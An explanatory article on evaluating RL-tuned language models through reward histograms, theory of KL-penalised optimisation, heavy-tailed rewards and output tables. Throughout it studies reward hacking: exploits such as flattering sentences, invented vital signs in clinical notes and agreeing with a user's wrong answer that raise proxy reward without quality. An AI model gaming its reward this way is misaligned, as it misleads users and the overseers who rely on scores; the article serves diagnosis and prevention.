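# Reward histograms, output tables and close reading in the evaluation of RL-tuned language models

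## How language models are tuned by reward, and what an average reward reports

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Picking tokens one after another according to these probabilities produces an output. Developers of chat assistants train such networks in stages, and one of the last is usually reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the highly rewarded outputs more probable. Papers and training logs mostly summarise the result as the average reward. This average rises when the outputs get better, but it also rises when the model produces more outputs that the scoring procedure rates too highly, and nobody can tell from the average alone which has happened.

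### From base model to RL-tuned model

The example prompt for each stage is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer is a sponge.

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model, which has learned how texts continue. Nothing in that training marks a question as something to answer. After the riddle, the model may well produce another, since riddles often appear in lists.

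People then write example answers to many prompts, and developers train the base model further on these examples to produce the supervised model (SFT, for supervised fine-tuning). Given the riddle, this model attempts an answer, though perhaps a wrong one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain why developers rarely stop at supervised fine-tuning. Good example answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, people can compare two answers much more easily than they can write the ideal one.

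Reinforcement learning usually starts from the supervised model. In each round, the current model generates outputs for a batch of prompts, the scoring procedure assigns each one a reward, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the model's probabilities a little. If "A sponge" gets a higher reward than "A bucket", the next checkpoint (saved version of the model) gives "A sponge" a somewhat higher probability. Many such rounds produce the RL-tuned model.

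*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the run that made this sequence standard. The run started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and used about 13,000 prompts for the supervised stage, 33,000 for collecting human rankings of outputs, and 31,000, without human answers, for reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Tuning of this kind can bring large and real gains, so a rising reward is not suspicious in itself. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still present the same stages as the standard pipeline, alongside shorter methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate scoring model.

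### Where the reward comes from

For open-ended tasks the usual source is a reward model, a second network that gives each output a numerical score. Developers train it on preferences: people see two or more outputs to one prompt and pick the better. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a tutorial of 2022, gives the reason for asking for rankings and not for marks out of ten, namely that different people's marks are noisy and do not share a scale. Training then fits scores r to the choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer output y₁ to output y₂ is

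1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)))).

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Some developers use an AI model instead of people to make the comparisons, which is cheaper but carries that model's biases into the reward.

When a program can test the output, an automatic check can replace the reward model. Code, for example, gets a reward of 1 if it passes its unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its results with expected ones) and 0 if it fails. For the riddle, a crude check might search the output for the word "sponge". Such a reward has little noise, but it covers only what the check tests, so "It is certainly not a sponge" would pass.

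A rubric lies between these. It is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a judge model decides whether the output meets each one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential facts, important reasoning, optional extras and pitfalls. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the reward is the total weight of the desired criteria that the output meets and the undesired ones that it avoids, divided by the total weight of all criteria, with minus signs ignored throughout. Suppose the riddle's rubric gives 5 for naming a sponge, 3 for explaining how the holes hold water, and −2 for offering several rival answers. The output "A sponge" then earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

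### The training objective

Training on the reward alone tends to go wrong, for reasons that the next part takes up, so developers usually subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model. The form below comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to text:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

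- x is the prompt and y the output.
- r(x,y) is the reward from the reward model, check or rubric.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to output y after prompt x.
- ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives to the same output. The starting model stays fixed throughout.
- β is a positive number that sets the size of the charge, and log is the natural logarithm.
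- R(x,y) is what remains after the charge, and it is this quantity that the algorithm maximises on average.

Suppose the starting model gave "A sponge" a probability of 0.02 and training has raised it to 0.40. The ratio is 20, and its logarithm is about 3.0. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.30, which reduces a reward of 1 to 0.70. Averaged over the tuned model's outputs, the logarithm of the ratio equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned model from the starting model. This divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities diverge. The penalty is called the KL penalty.

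Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to preserve some variety in the outputs and to keep the model within the range of texts on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent, because their raters judged only style. According to Hugging Face, training without the penalty can produce gibberish that gets a high score. The average of R is lower than the average of r by β times the KL divergence, so a "reward" reported in a training log needs to be labeled as one or the other.

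### Proxy rewards, exploits and over-optimisation

Whatever its source, r is a proxy reward, a score that training maximises in place of the quality it stands for. Liu and colleagues write the unobserved quality as u(x,y) and point out that a reward model can agree well with u on the outputs that people compared and still fail later. Training searches for outputs with a high r. Some of these have a high r because u is high and others because r happens to overestimate u, and many of them may be unlike anything in the comparison data.

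An exploit is a recurring output pattern that raises the proxy reward without improving the quality that reward is meant to measure. For example, listing fifty household objects, including a sponge, would be an exploit under the crude check for the riddle. Reward hacking means learning an exploit in training. Over-optimisation means continuing to train after a higher proxy reward no longer means better outputs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation more narrowly, as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. That definition excludes runs where quality only stalls.

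Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then optimised language models against the proxies while tracking both scores. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold reward fell less. Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers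 added one, it acted like stopping the run early and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

The sponge riddle comes from Gao and colleagues, who used it to illustrate best-of-n sampling, a method that leaves the model unchanged, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The winner among 10 draws was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The winner among 100 draws was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The winner among 30,000 draws described a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues warn that single prompts follow the trend less cleanly than averages over many prompts. The pothole result is also a reminder that the gold reward is itself a model's score.

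Later work has found similar gaps with newer models. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how far more preference data pushes the peak back. The best gold reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy. That is very slow growth: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by about 40%. (For their smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well, and they reweighted or selected existing outputs instead of training a model.)

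Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions with rubric rewards, then rescored the outputs with a panel of three stronger judge models. With a weak judge supplying the training reward, that reward rose steeply, while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Yet in all of the main runs, the training reward peaked at the final checkpoint or one evaluation before it, so anyone choosing a checkpoint by average reward would have kept training. Using a stronger judge for training narrowed the gap between the two rewards considerably. Even then, judges without the rubric preferred the model from which training had started, while judges with the rubric preferred the RL-tuned model.

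### What the average estimates

Stated exactly, the average reward is an estimate of

E[r(x,y)], with x drawn from a set of prompts D and y drawn from π(·|x),

the proxy reward to expect from one output of this checkpoint to one prompt from this set. Change the prompts, the sampling settings or the reward model, and the quantity changes too, even if the network stays the same. With a pass-or-fail check it is simply the pass rate. With a reward model its absolute value means little because of the arbitrary zero, and researchers often shift the scale so that the starting model averages 0. Scoring more outputs makes the estimate more precise. But it becomes more precise about r, and no number of outputs turns it into an estimate of u.

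Even as a summary of r, the average reward leaves out a great deal. For example, suppose two RL-tuned checkpoints, A and B, each produce five outputs for the riddle. The ten rewards are invented, and the supervised model's average on the same scale is 0.4.

| Output | Reward, checkpoint A | Reward, checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
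| 5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A report of average reward would show the same improvement for both checkpoints, from 0.4 to 1.2. At checkpoint A, every output scores well above the old average, while at checkpoint B, three outputs score about the same as before and the whole gain comes from the other two.

### Three further kinds of evidence

A histogram of the rewards makes that difference visible, because it shows whether most outputs moved up a little or a few moved up a lot. Theory offers some guidance on which shapes to expect as optimisation proceeds. The histogram doesn't show whether the two outputs at 2.4 deserve their score. Checkpoint B may have begun to solve the riddle two times in five, or it may be producing a long, confident paragraph that names no object and that the reward model overrates. Checkpoint A's rewards could also be inflated, since an exploit that appears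 in every output would raise all five.

An output table has one prompt per row, with columns for the outputs of the base, supervised and RL-tuned models and their rewards. Reading across a row, a reader can see how the text changed as the reward went up. For example, if the supervised model answered a riddle with "A sponge" and got a reward of 0.5, and the RL-tuned model gave the same answer within three paragraphs of text and got 2.4, the extra reward came with the added text rather than a better answer.

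Judging whether those paragraphs are any good takes careful reading by someone who knows the task and does not rely on the score. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues printed samples of their models' outputs so that readers could judge for themselves. They did this because the same contracting firm had supplied the labels for both training and evaluation, and a good result might show only that the models had fitted those labelers' habits.

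## What theory predicts for the shape of the reward distribution

The exact maximum of the KL-penalised training objective has a simple formula, which shows how a histogram of rewards should change as developers weaken the penalty.

### The model that maximises reward minus penalty

For a single prompt x, Ziegler and colleagues gave the form of the model that maximises the average of R(x,y), the reward after the KL penalty with coefficient β:

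π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A one-point lead in reward multiplies an output's odds against another output by 2.7 when β = 1 and by 7.4 when β = 0.5.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms in the formula and solving for the reward gives r = β·log(π*/ρ) + β·log Z. Put this into R(x,y) and average over the outputs of π, and what remains is

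β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every π. The second is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximum. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising outputs, reaches the same formula with Lagrange multipliers.

An output that the starting model cannot produce has ρ = 0, and its probability stays at zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as β approaches 0, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those the starting model supports. It also describes PPO as only an approximate way of reaching the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured how far training fell short of the optimum on a small model, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, their trained models were still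 well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula is therefore best read as the end point that training moves towards.

### From outputs to a histogram

Let λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. The factor exp(λr) depends on an output only through its reward, so all outputs with the same reward gain or lose probability in the same proportion. If p(r) is the starting model's reward distribution for this prompt, the tuned model's distribution is

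p(r)·exp(λr) / Z.

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Its effect on a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ follows from completing the square in the exponent:

−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + λr = −(r − μ − λσ²)²/(2σ²) + λμ + λ²σ²/2

The first term on the right belongs to a normal distribution with mean μ + λσ² and the same standard deviation. The bell curve slides to the right by λσ² and keeps its width. The other two terms do not contain r, and together they are log Z. As *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives, the KL divergence of a tilted distribution is λ times its average reward minus log Z, which here comes to

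λ(μ + λσ²) − (λμ + λ²σ²/2) = λ²σ²/2.

The gain in average reward is thus σ times the square root of twice the KL divergence, so doubling the gain requires four times the divergence.

These formulas assume that the bell shape continues far beyond any reward in a sample. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a variance of 1 under the starting model and used β = 0.1 for news summaries, which makes λ = 10. If the rewards for one prompt had a standard deviation of 1, the average would have to rise by ten standard deviations. In a normal distribution, the probability of a reward beyond that point is less than 10⁻²³, so nobody could draw a large enough sample from the starting model to check the shape there.

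### Why a pooled histogram need not follow the rule

The tilting rule holds for each prompt separately, but most published histograms pool outputs to many prompts. Because the normaliser Z(x) differs between prompts, tilting the pooled histogram would give more weight to prompts with a large Z(x), but training cannot change how often each prompt occurs.

Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the starting model's rewards have a mean of −2 on the hard prompt and 2 on the easy one, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. At λ = 1 each mean rises by 1, to −1 and 3, so the overall average is 1. Applying the rule to the pooled histogram would put 98% of the weight on the easy prompt and wrongly predict an average of 2.9. Aouad and colleagues, who used tilting as an idealised form of reinforcement learning, avoided this error by computing the weights for each prompt on its own pool of 8,192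 sampled responses and then averaging across prompts.

Differences in spread between prompts can also produce a second peak. Take two prompts with mean reward 0 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. The starting model's pooled rewards form a single peak. At λ = 1, the first prompt's mean moves by 0.25 and the second's by 4, and the pooled histogram has two peaks, although neither prompt has an exploit.

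### A rare exploit and a second peak

Now take one prompt for which 99.9% of the starting model's outputs have normally distributed rewards, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining 0.1% are an exploit with a reward of 6. Tilting multiplies the total weight of the ordinary outputs by exp(λ²/2) and the weight of the exploit by exp(6λ), so the exploit's share becomes

0.001·exp(6λ) / (0.999·exp(λ²/2) + 0.001·exp(6λ)).

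To compare reward with quality, assume that the ordinary outputs deserve their rewards and that the exploit deserves 0.

| λ | Exploit's share of outputs | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 19.7% | 1.98 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 72.5% | 4.76 | 0.41 |

The average reward can only rise as λ increases, whatever the outputs contain, because its slope with respect to λ equals the variance of the tuned model's rewards, which cannot be negative. Average quality, however, peaks and then falls, which is a small example of over-optimisation. In the histogram, the ordinary outputs form a bell that moves from 0 to 1.5, while a separate spike at 6 grows from almost nothing until it contains most of the outputs.

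Inspecting the reward model beforehand would probably have given little warning, because the correlation between reward and quality over the starting model's outputs in this example is 0.98. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyses a similar case with one good output and many bad ones that a judge model overrates by a margin γ. The bad outputs have a small total probability ε, so the judge's average error on ordinary samples is of the order of ε and the judge looks well calibrated. Tilting still multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(λγ).

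They also applied the formula to probabilities from a real language model with 27 billion parameters. The model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. Their judge rewarded agreement with the user. The untuned model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and tilting at λ = 4 raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on answers drawn from the untuned model left the error above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct and so seldom exposed the judge's mistake. The experiment involved no training, so it isolates the effect of the tilt.

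Their other experiment did involve training. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes for a judge that rewarded documented vital signs. The researchers first had another model revise the judge's rubric in the light of eight labelled notes from the untrained model. Even so, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs went from 1.6% to 19.8% over 128 updates. (A stronger language model, not a physician, flagged the inventions.)

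### When the exploit stays inside the main peak

The second peak appeared because a reward of 6 lies far outside the ordinary range. If the exploit is worth 2 instead, its share at λ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is 0.24%, 0.45% and 0.65%. The average reward is then 0.50, 1.00 and 1.50, almost the same as for the ordinary outputs alone. At λ = 1.5, about 17% of all outputs are ordinary ones with rewards between 1.75 and 2.25, so an extra 0.65% in that range makes no visible bump. The exploit's share peaks at 0.73% at λ = 2 and then shrinks, because ordinary outputs with rewards above 2 take a larger share.

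A more common exploit with a smaller bonus can do more damage and be just as hard to see in the histogram. Suppose 5% of the starting model's outputs end with a flattering sentence, and the reward model adds 1 point for it. Assume that rewards are normal with mean 1 for the flattering outputs and mean 0 for the rest, both with a standard deviation of 1. Tilting shifts both distributions by the same distance and multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(λ), so the share of flattering outputs rises to 19% at λ = 1.5 and 51% at λ = 3. The two means stay one standard deviation apart, which is too close to form separate peaks, so the histogram remains a single hump that moves to the right.

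### Light and heavy tails

In all these examples, very high rewards are extremely rare or absent. A distribution has a light upper tail if the probability of a reward above t shrinks at least as fast as some exponential exp(−at) with a > 0. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this probability shrinks more slowly than every such exponential. For example, it might be 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, so that doubling t divides the probability by only 8, however large t is. The normaliser Z is infinite for such a distribution at any positive λ, so the tilting formula no longer describes an optimum.

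Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any positive number ε, there is a policy (a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs) with average reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting model below ε. Their construction raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and slightly lowers all other probabilities in proportion. The average reward rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·log((c/t)/P(r > t)), which goes to zero as t grows.

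With the 1/t³ distribution, c = 10 and t = 10,000, one output in a thousand now has a reward above 10,000, compared with one in a trillion from the starting model. Rewards above that threshold average 15,000, so the overall average rises by about 15, for a KL divergence of 0.02. A normal distribution with standard deviation 1 would allow a gain of 0.2 at the same divergence. Raising t to a million keeps the gain at 15 and cuts the divergence to 0.0003.

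Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can move only a little when the KL divergence is small. So if the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and quality itself has a light tail, average quality stays at about the starting model's level while the proxy reward grows without limit. A histogram of such a policy's rewards would look almost unchanged. Among 1,000 outputs from the first policy above, there is a 37% chance that none has a reward above 10,000.

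The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training need not find them. They produced the effect deliberately by training a model with 1 billion parameters on a reward with an added heavy-tailed term, based on how many times the word "the" appeared. Although they adjusted the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, the outputs still filled with "the" and the proxy reward passed a billion. Clipping the reward (capping it at a fixed value) would have prevented this.

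If error and quality are light-tailed and statistically independent, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality provably grows without bound as the penalty goes to zero. Independence is the doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality is standard normal and the reward errs only on outputs with quality between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The very highest rewards then come from mediocre outputs with large errors, and selecting for them brings average quality back to 0. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. The earlier example of the exploit worth 6 also showed that light tails alone do not prevent over-optimisation.

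### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 2 7B. For each set of scores, they drew a histogram and a plot comparing its quantiles with those of a normal distribution. For Starling they also used the Hill estimator, which is computed from the largest values and should level off if the tail is heavy.

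The smaller model's rewards on random tokens were close to normally distributed. Starling's rewards on the Llama texts were too, and the Hill estimator did not stabilize on them. On random tokens, Starling's rewards were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that a policy using it in 1% of its outputs would have a KL divergence of about 13, while its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

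They concluded that the rewards are consistent with light-tailed error. They did not show that the error is light-tailed, because they measured the reward rather than the error and could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Two years later, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, still describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also trained a model to attack a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters by feeding it raw token sequences, including nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards in that run developed a clearly heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. A reward model can therefore look safe on the starting model's outputs but produce extreme scores once training exploits its weaknesses.

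### Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty

The main result of Zhang and colleagues for language models concerns a different penalty. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α greater than 1, is

D_α(π‖ρ) = (1/(α − 1))·log E_ρ[(π/ρ)^α],

where E_ρ is the average over the starting model's outputs. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Because the ratio π/ρ enters with a power, a very large ratio on a few outputs is expensive. For the policy above that gained 15 points of reward at a KL divergence of 0.02, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 13.8. When t moves to a million and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003, the Rényi divergence rises to 18.4.

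Zhang and colleagues prove that at a fixed Rényi divergence the gain in average reward has a finite upper bound, provided the chance of a reward more than s away from its mean shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(s/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. Values of θ below 1 include genuinely heavy tails. (The 1/t³ distribution has a still heavier tail and lies outside this theorem.)

The best policy under a Rényi limit also has a different shape. It gives each output the weight ρ(y|x)·(r − t)^(1/(α−1)) if the reward exceeds a threshold t, and no weight otherwise. For α = 2, the weight grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. In the example with the exploit worth 6, this policy with a threshold of 0 has an average reward of 1.32 and produces the exploit in 1.5% of outputs. A KL penalty tuned to reach the same average reward would produce it in 9.5%. The Rényi policy's histogram would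 also have no outputs below the threshold.

In their training runs, Zhang and colleagues artificially made the reward heavy-tailed by raising its absolute value to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. A stronger reward model that was not used in training scored the outputs. Its score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the Rényi penalty, because all runs used the same coefficient and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs were penalised more heavily for any given change to the model. The evidence for higher quality is also, again, only the score of another reward model.

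### The same histogram from good outputs and bad

None of this theory can identify an exploit from the rewards alone. If the 0.1% of outputs with a reward of 6 were instead excellent answers that the starting model rarely produces and that deserve their score, the starting distribution p(r) would be the same. The tilted distribution would also be the same at every λ, with the same average reward, variance, KL divergence and second peak. But at λ = 1.5, average quality would be 4.76 with excellent answers in the peak and 0.41 with exploits.

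A histogram with a single peak can also hide an exploit in half of the outputs, as with flattery, and two peaks may only reflect two kinds of prompt. The histogram still gives a range of rewards to look into, and tuning makes outputs in that range much easier to obtain. At λ = 1.5, two draws from the tuned model have a 92% chance of including at least one output from the upper peak. The starting model would need about 2,600 draws for the same chance.

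## Reward histograms from training runs: how to draw and read them

TRL is Hugging Face's library for training language models by reinforcement learning. *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, an example in the documentation for version 0.1.1, reports rewards from before and after a small training run. The example is dated, since it uses the small version of GPT-2 from 2019, but its script is short enough to check line by line. The starting model was GPT-2 after one pass through a dataset of IMDB film reviews. It received the first two to seven tokens of a real review and added between four and fifteen more. A sentiment classifier then scored the opening and the continuation together, and its raw score for "positive" served as the reward. For example, "this movie was really good!!" gets 2.56 and "this movie was really bad!!" gets −2.73.

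After about two hours of PPO on one GPU, the script generated two continuations for each of 16 prompts, one with the starting model and one with the tuned model.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.157 | 1.686 | +1.53 |
| Median reward | −0.547 | 2.480 | +3.03 |

The mean started above the median and ended well below it. The 16 rewards after training add up to about 27.0. Each of the top eight is at least as high as the median, so together they account for at least 19.8. The bottom eight therefore add up to at most 7.1, an average of 0.89 or less. Half of the outputs score about as well as a plain sentence of praise, while the other half average much less.

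The mean and median do not show how the low scores are spread. Thirteen outputs at 2.5 and three at −1.8 would give nearly the same mean and median as nine outputs near 2.5 and seven at 0.65. In the first case, three reviews stayed hostile, while in the second, none are hostile but seven are lukewarm. A histogram would show the difference at a glance.

The median also exaggerates changes when rewards form two clusters, as sentiment scores tend to do. If all rewards are either −2.5 or 2.5 and the share of positive outputs rises from 45% to 55%, the mean goes up by 0.5 and the median by 5.

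### What sixteen prompts can establish

If the rewards have a standard deviation of 2, which is plausible for a scale on which praise and abuse lie about five points apart, the mean of 16 rewards has a standard error of 0.5. If the two sets are also independent, the 95% interval for the gain in mean reward is roughly 0.1 to 2.9. The run very probably raised the average, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. The median is no more precise, since a 98% interval for it runs from the fourth-lowest to the fourth-highest of the 16 values, which covers most of the sample.

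Rare patterns are even harder to detect, since an exploit in 5% of the tuned model's outputs has a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16. The prompts also came from the training data. Training used about 20,000 of the 24,895 reviews, probably including around 13 of the 16 prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the model behaves on new prompts.

At every step, the same script logged the mean, the standard deviation and all 256 rewards of the batch, along with a table of prompts, outputs and rewards. Its closing summary used far less than this. With 256 outputs, the standard error of the mean would fall to 0.125, and a histogram starts to have a readable shape.

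### The lower tail

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, used the same classifier, again with GPT-2, to study the low-scoring outputs that ordinary training leaves behind. They drew separate histograms for the prompts alone, the supervised model, a model tuned on average reward and a model tuned on conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is the average over the worst outputs only:

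CVaR_α = E[r | r ≤ q_α],

where q_α is the reward that a share α of outputs do not exceed. The invented checkpoints A and B from the sponge riddle both had an average reward of 1.2. At α = 40%, CVaR is the average of the two worst outputs in five, which comes to 1.15 for A and 0.35 for B. It is a useful number to print beside the mean.

Chaudhary and colleagues trained their risk-averse model on whole batches at first, then gradually narrowed the training to the outputs with the lowest rewards. They also sorted the prompts from most to least negative and plotted the reward in each quantile. The risk-averse model scored higher in every quantile, most clearly on the most negative prompts. One such prompt scored −2.92. The model tuned for average reward continued it with text that scored −2.84, barely an improvement, while the risk-averse model's continuation scored 0.29.

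An improvement in the lower tail is only an improvement in the proxy reward. Another prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at the words "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which raised the reward by 3.7 points but made the review contradict itself.

Chaudhary and colleagues object to safety methods that limit the average harmfulness score, such as that of Dai and colleagues (2023), because very harmless outputs can then offset harmful ones. Separate histograms of two scores, such as helpfulness and harmfulness, have a related weakness, because they don't show which scores belong to the same output. If half of the outputs are very helpful and half are harmful, the histograms look the same whether these are the same half or opposite halves. A scatter plot with one score on each axis shows the difference.

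### One reward model, and then a second

Histograms from different checkpoints are comparable only if the same version of the reward model scored all the outputs. Training runs often replace the reward model. In their runs with continuous human feedback, Ziegler and colleagues retrained it 19 times, each time starting with a new random output layer. They rescaled each version's rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting model. This keeps the axis roughly stable, but two versions can still rank the same outputs differently.

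Without such rescaling, changing only the reward model's random seed can shift a histogram by more than the standard deviation of the rewards in it. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an earlier OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts and trained each reward model with four random seeds. For the 2.8-billion-parameter models, the average reward on the validation data had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds, while the rewards from a single model had a standard deviation of 1.4.

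The size of the reward model matters too. When Huang and colleagues compared their reward models' preferences with those of GPT-3.5, the larger models agreed with it on 73% and 77% of pairs, but the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, agreed on only about 40%, which is worse than chance. GPT-3.5's preferences are not a definitive measure of summary quality, but a histogram of the smallest model's rewards would be a poor guide to anything beyond those rewards.

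Scoring every checkpoint with the same reward model makes the checkpoints comparable, but the scores can still be wrong. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found that reward models lose accuracy when prompts or responses differ from their training data, and that unfamiliar responses reduce accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do. During a training run, the prompts stay the same but the responses change, so the last checkpoint's scores may well be the least reliable in the plot.

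The obvious remedy is to rescore everything with a reward model that was not used in training. Meta's researchers did this for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), where they trained RL-tuned versions in five successive rounds and chose among candidates by the rewards from their latest reward models. They first compared those rewards with quality ratings from three annotators on a seven-point scale and found that the two matched well. They then added a more general reward model, trained on open datasets, to check for drift away from human preferences, and saw none. In comparisons with ChatGPT, the latest version won by less when GPT-4 judged than when Meta's own reward models did, but it still won more than 60% of the time.

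Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models went much more seriously wrong. Their penalised rewards were higher than those of the other runs, yet a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Their KL divergences were about 50 and 85, which at β = 0.05 means penalties of about 2.5 and 4.3 points, so their raw rewards were higher still. In a histogram of the training reward model's scores, these two runs would have looked the best.

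### Prompts, sampling settings and bins

Each checkpoint should answer the same held-out prompts, with the same number of outputs per prompt and the same length limit. Sampling temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the program draws a token, so it affects how much the outputs and their rewards vary. For one RL-tuned version of *Llama 2*, the best temperature for picking the top output out of 10 to 100 was between 1.2 and 1.3, and it shifted from version to version. A histogram that looks narrow at temperature 0.7 may partly reflect this shift. It is reasonable to compare all checkpoints at the temperature planned for use, and then to repeat the plot at a higher one.

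Plotting software often chooses the bins for each panel separately, so a distribution from −3 to 3 can look the same as one from 1 to 3. The panels need the same bin edges and the same vertical scale, with shares of outputs instead of counts if the panels have different totals. The bins also have to cover the extreme values, because a plot cut off at the 99th percentile would hide a rare exploit with a very high reward.

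Small bumps in a histogram may be noise. A bar that should contain 25 outputs will often contain 20 or 30 by chance, and a bar that should contain 4 will often contain 2 or 6. If a bump disappears when you shift the bins by half their width, it was probably noise. A cumulative plot, which shows the share of outputs at or below each reward, doesn't require bins.

### Pairing the outputs by prompt

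Pooled histograms discard the information about which output belongs to which prompt. In the invented example below, two runs start from the same rewards.

| Prompt | Before | After run 1 | After run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

After training, both runs have the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, so their pooled histograms are identical. But run 1 raised the reward on every prompt by 1, while run 2 raised it by 4 on a single prompt and left the others unchanged. A histogram of each prompt's change in reward shows this difference.

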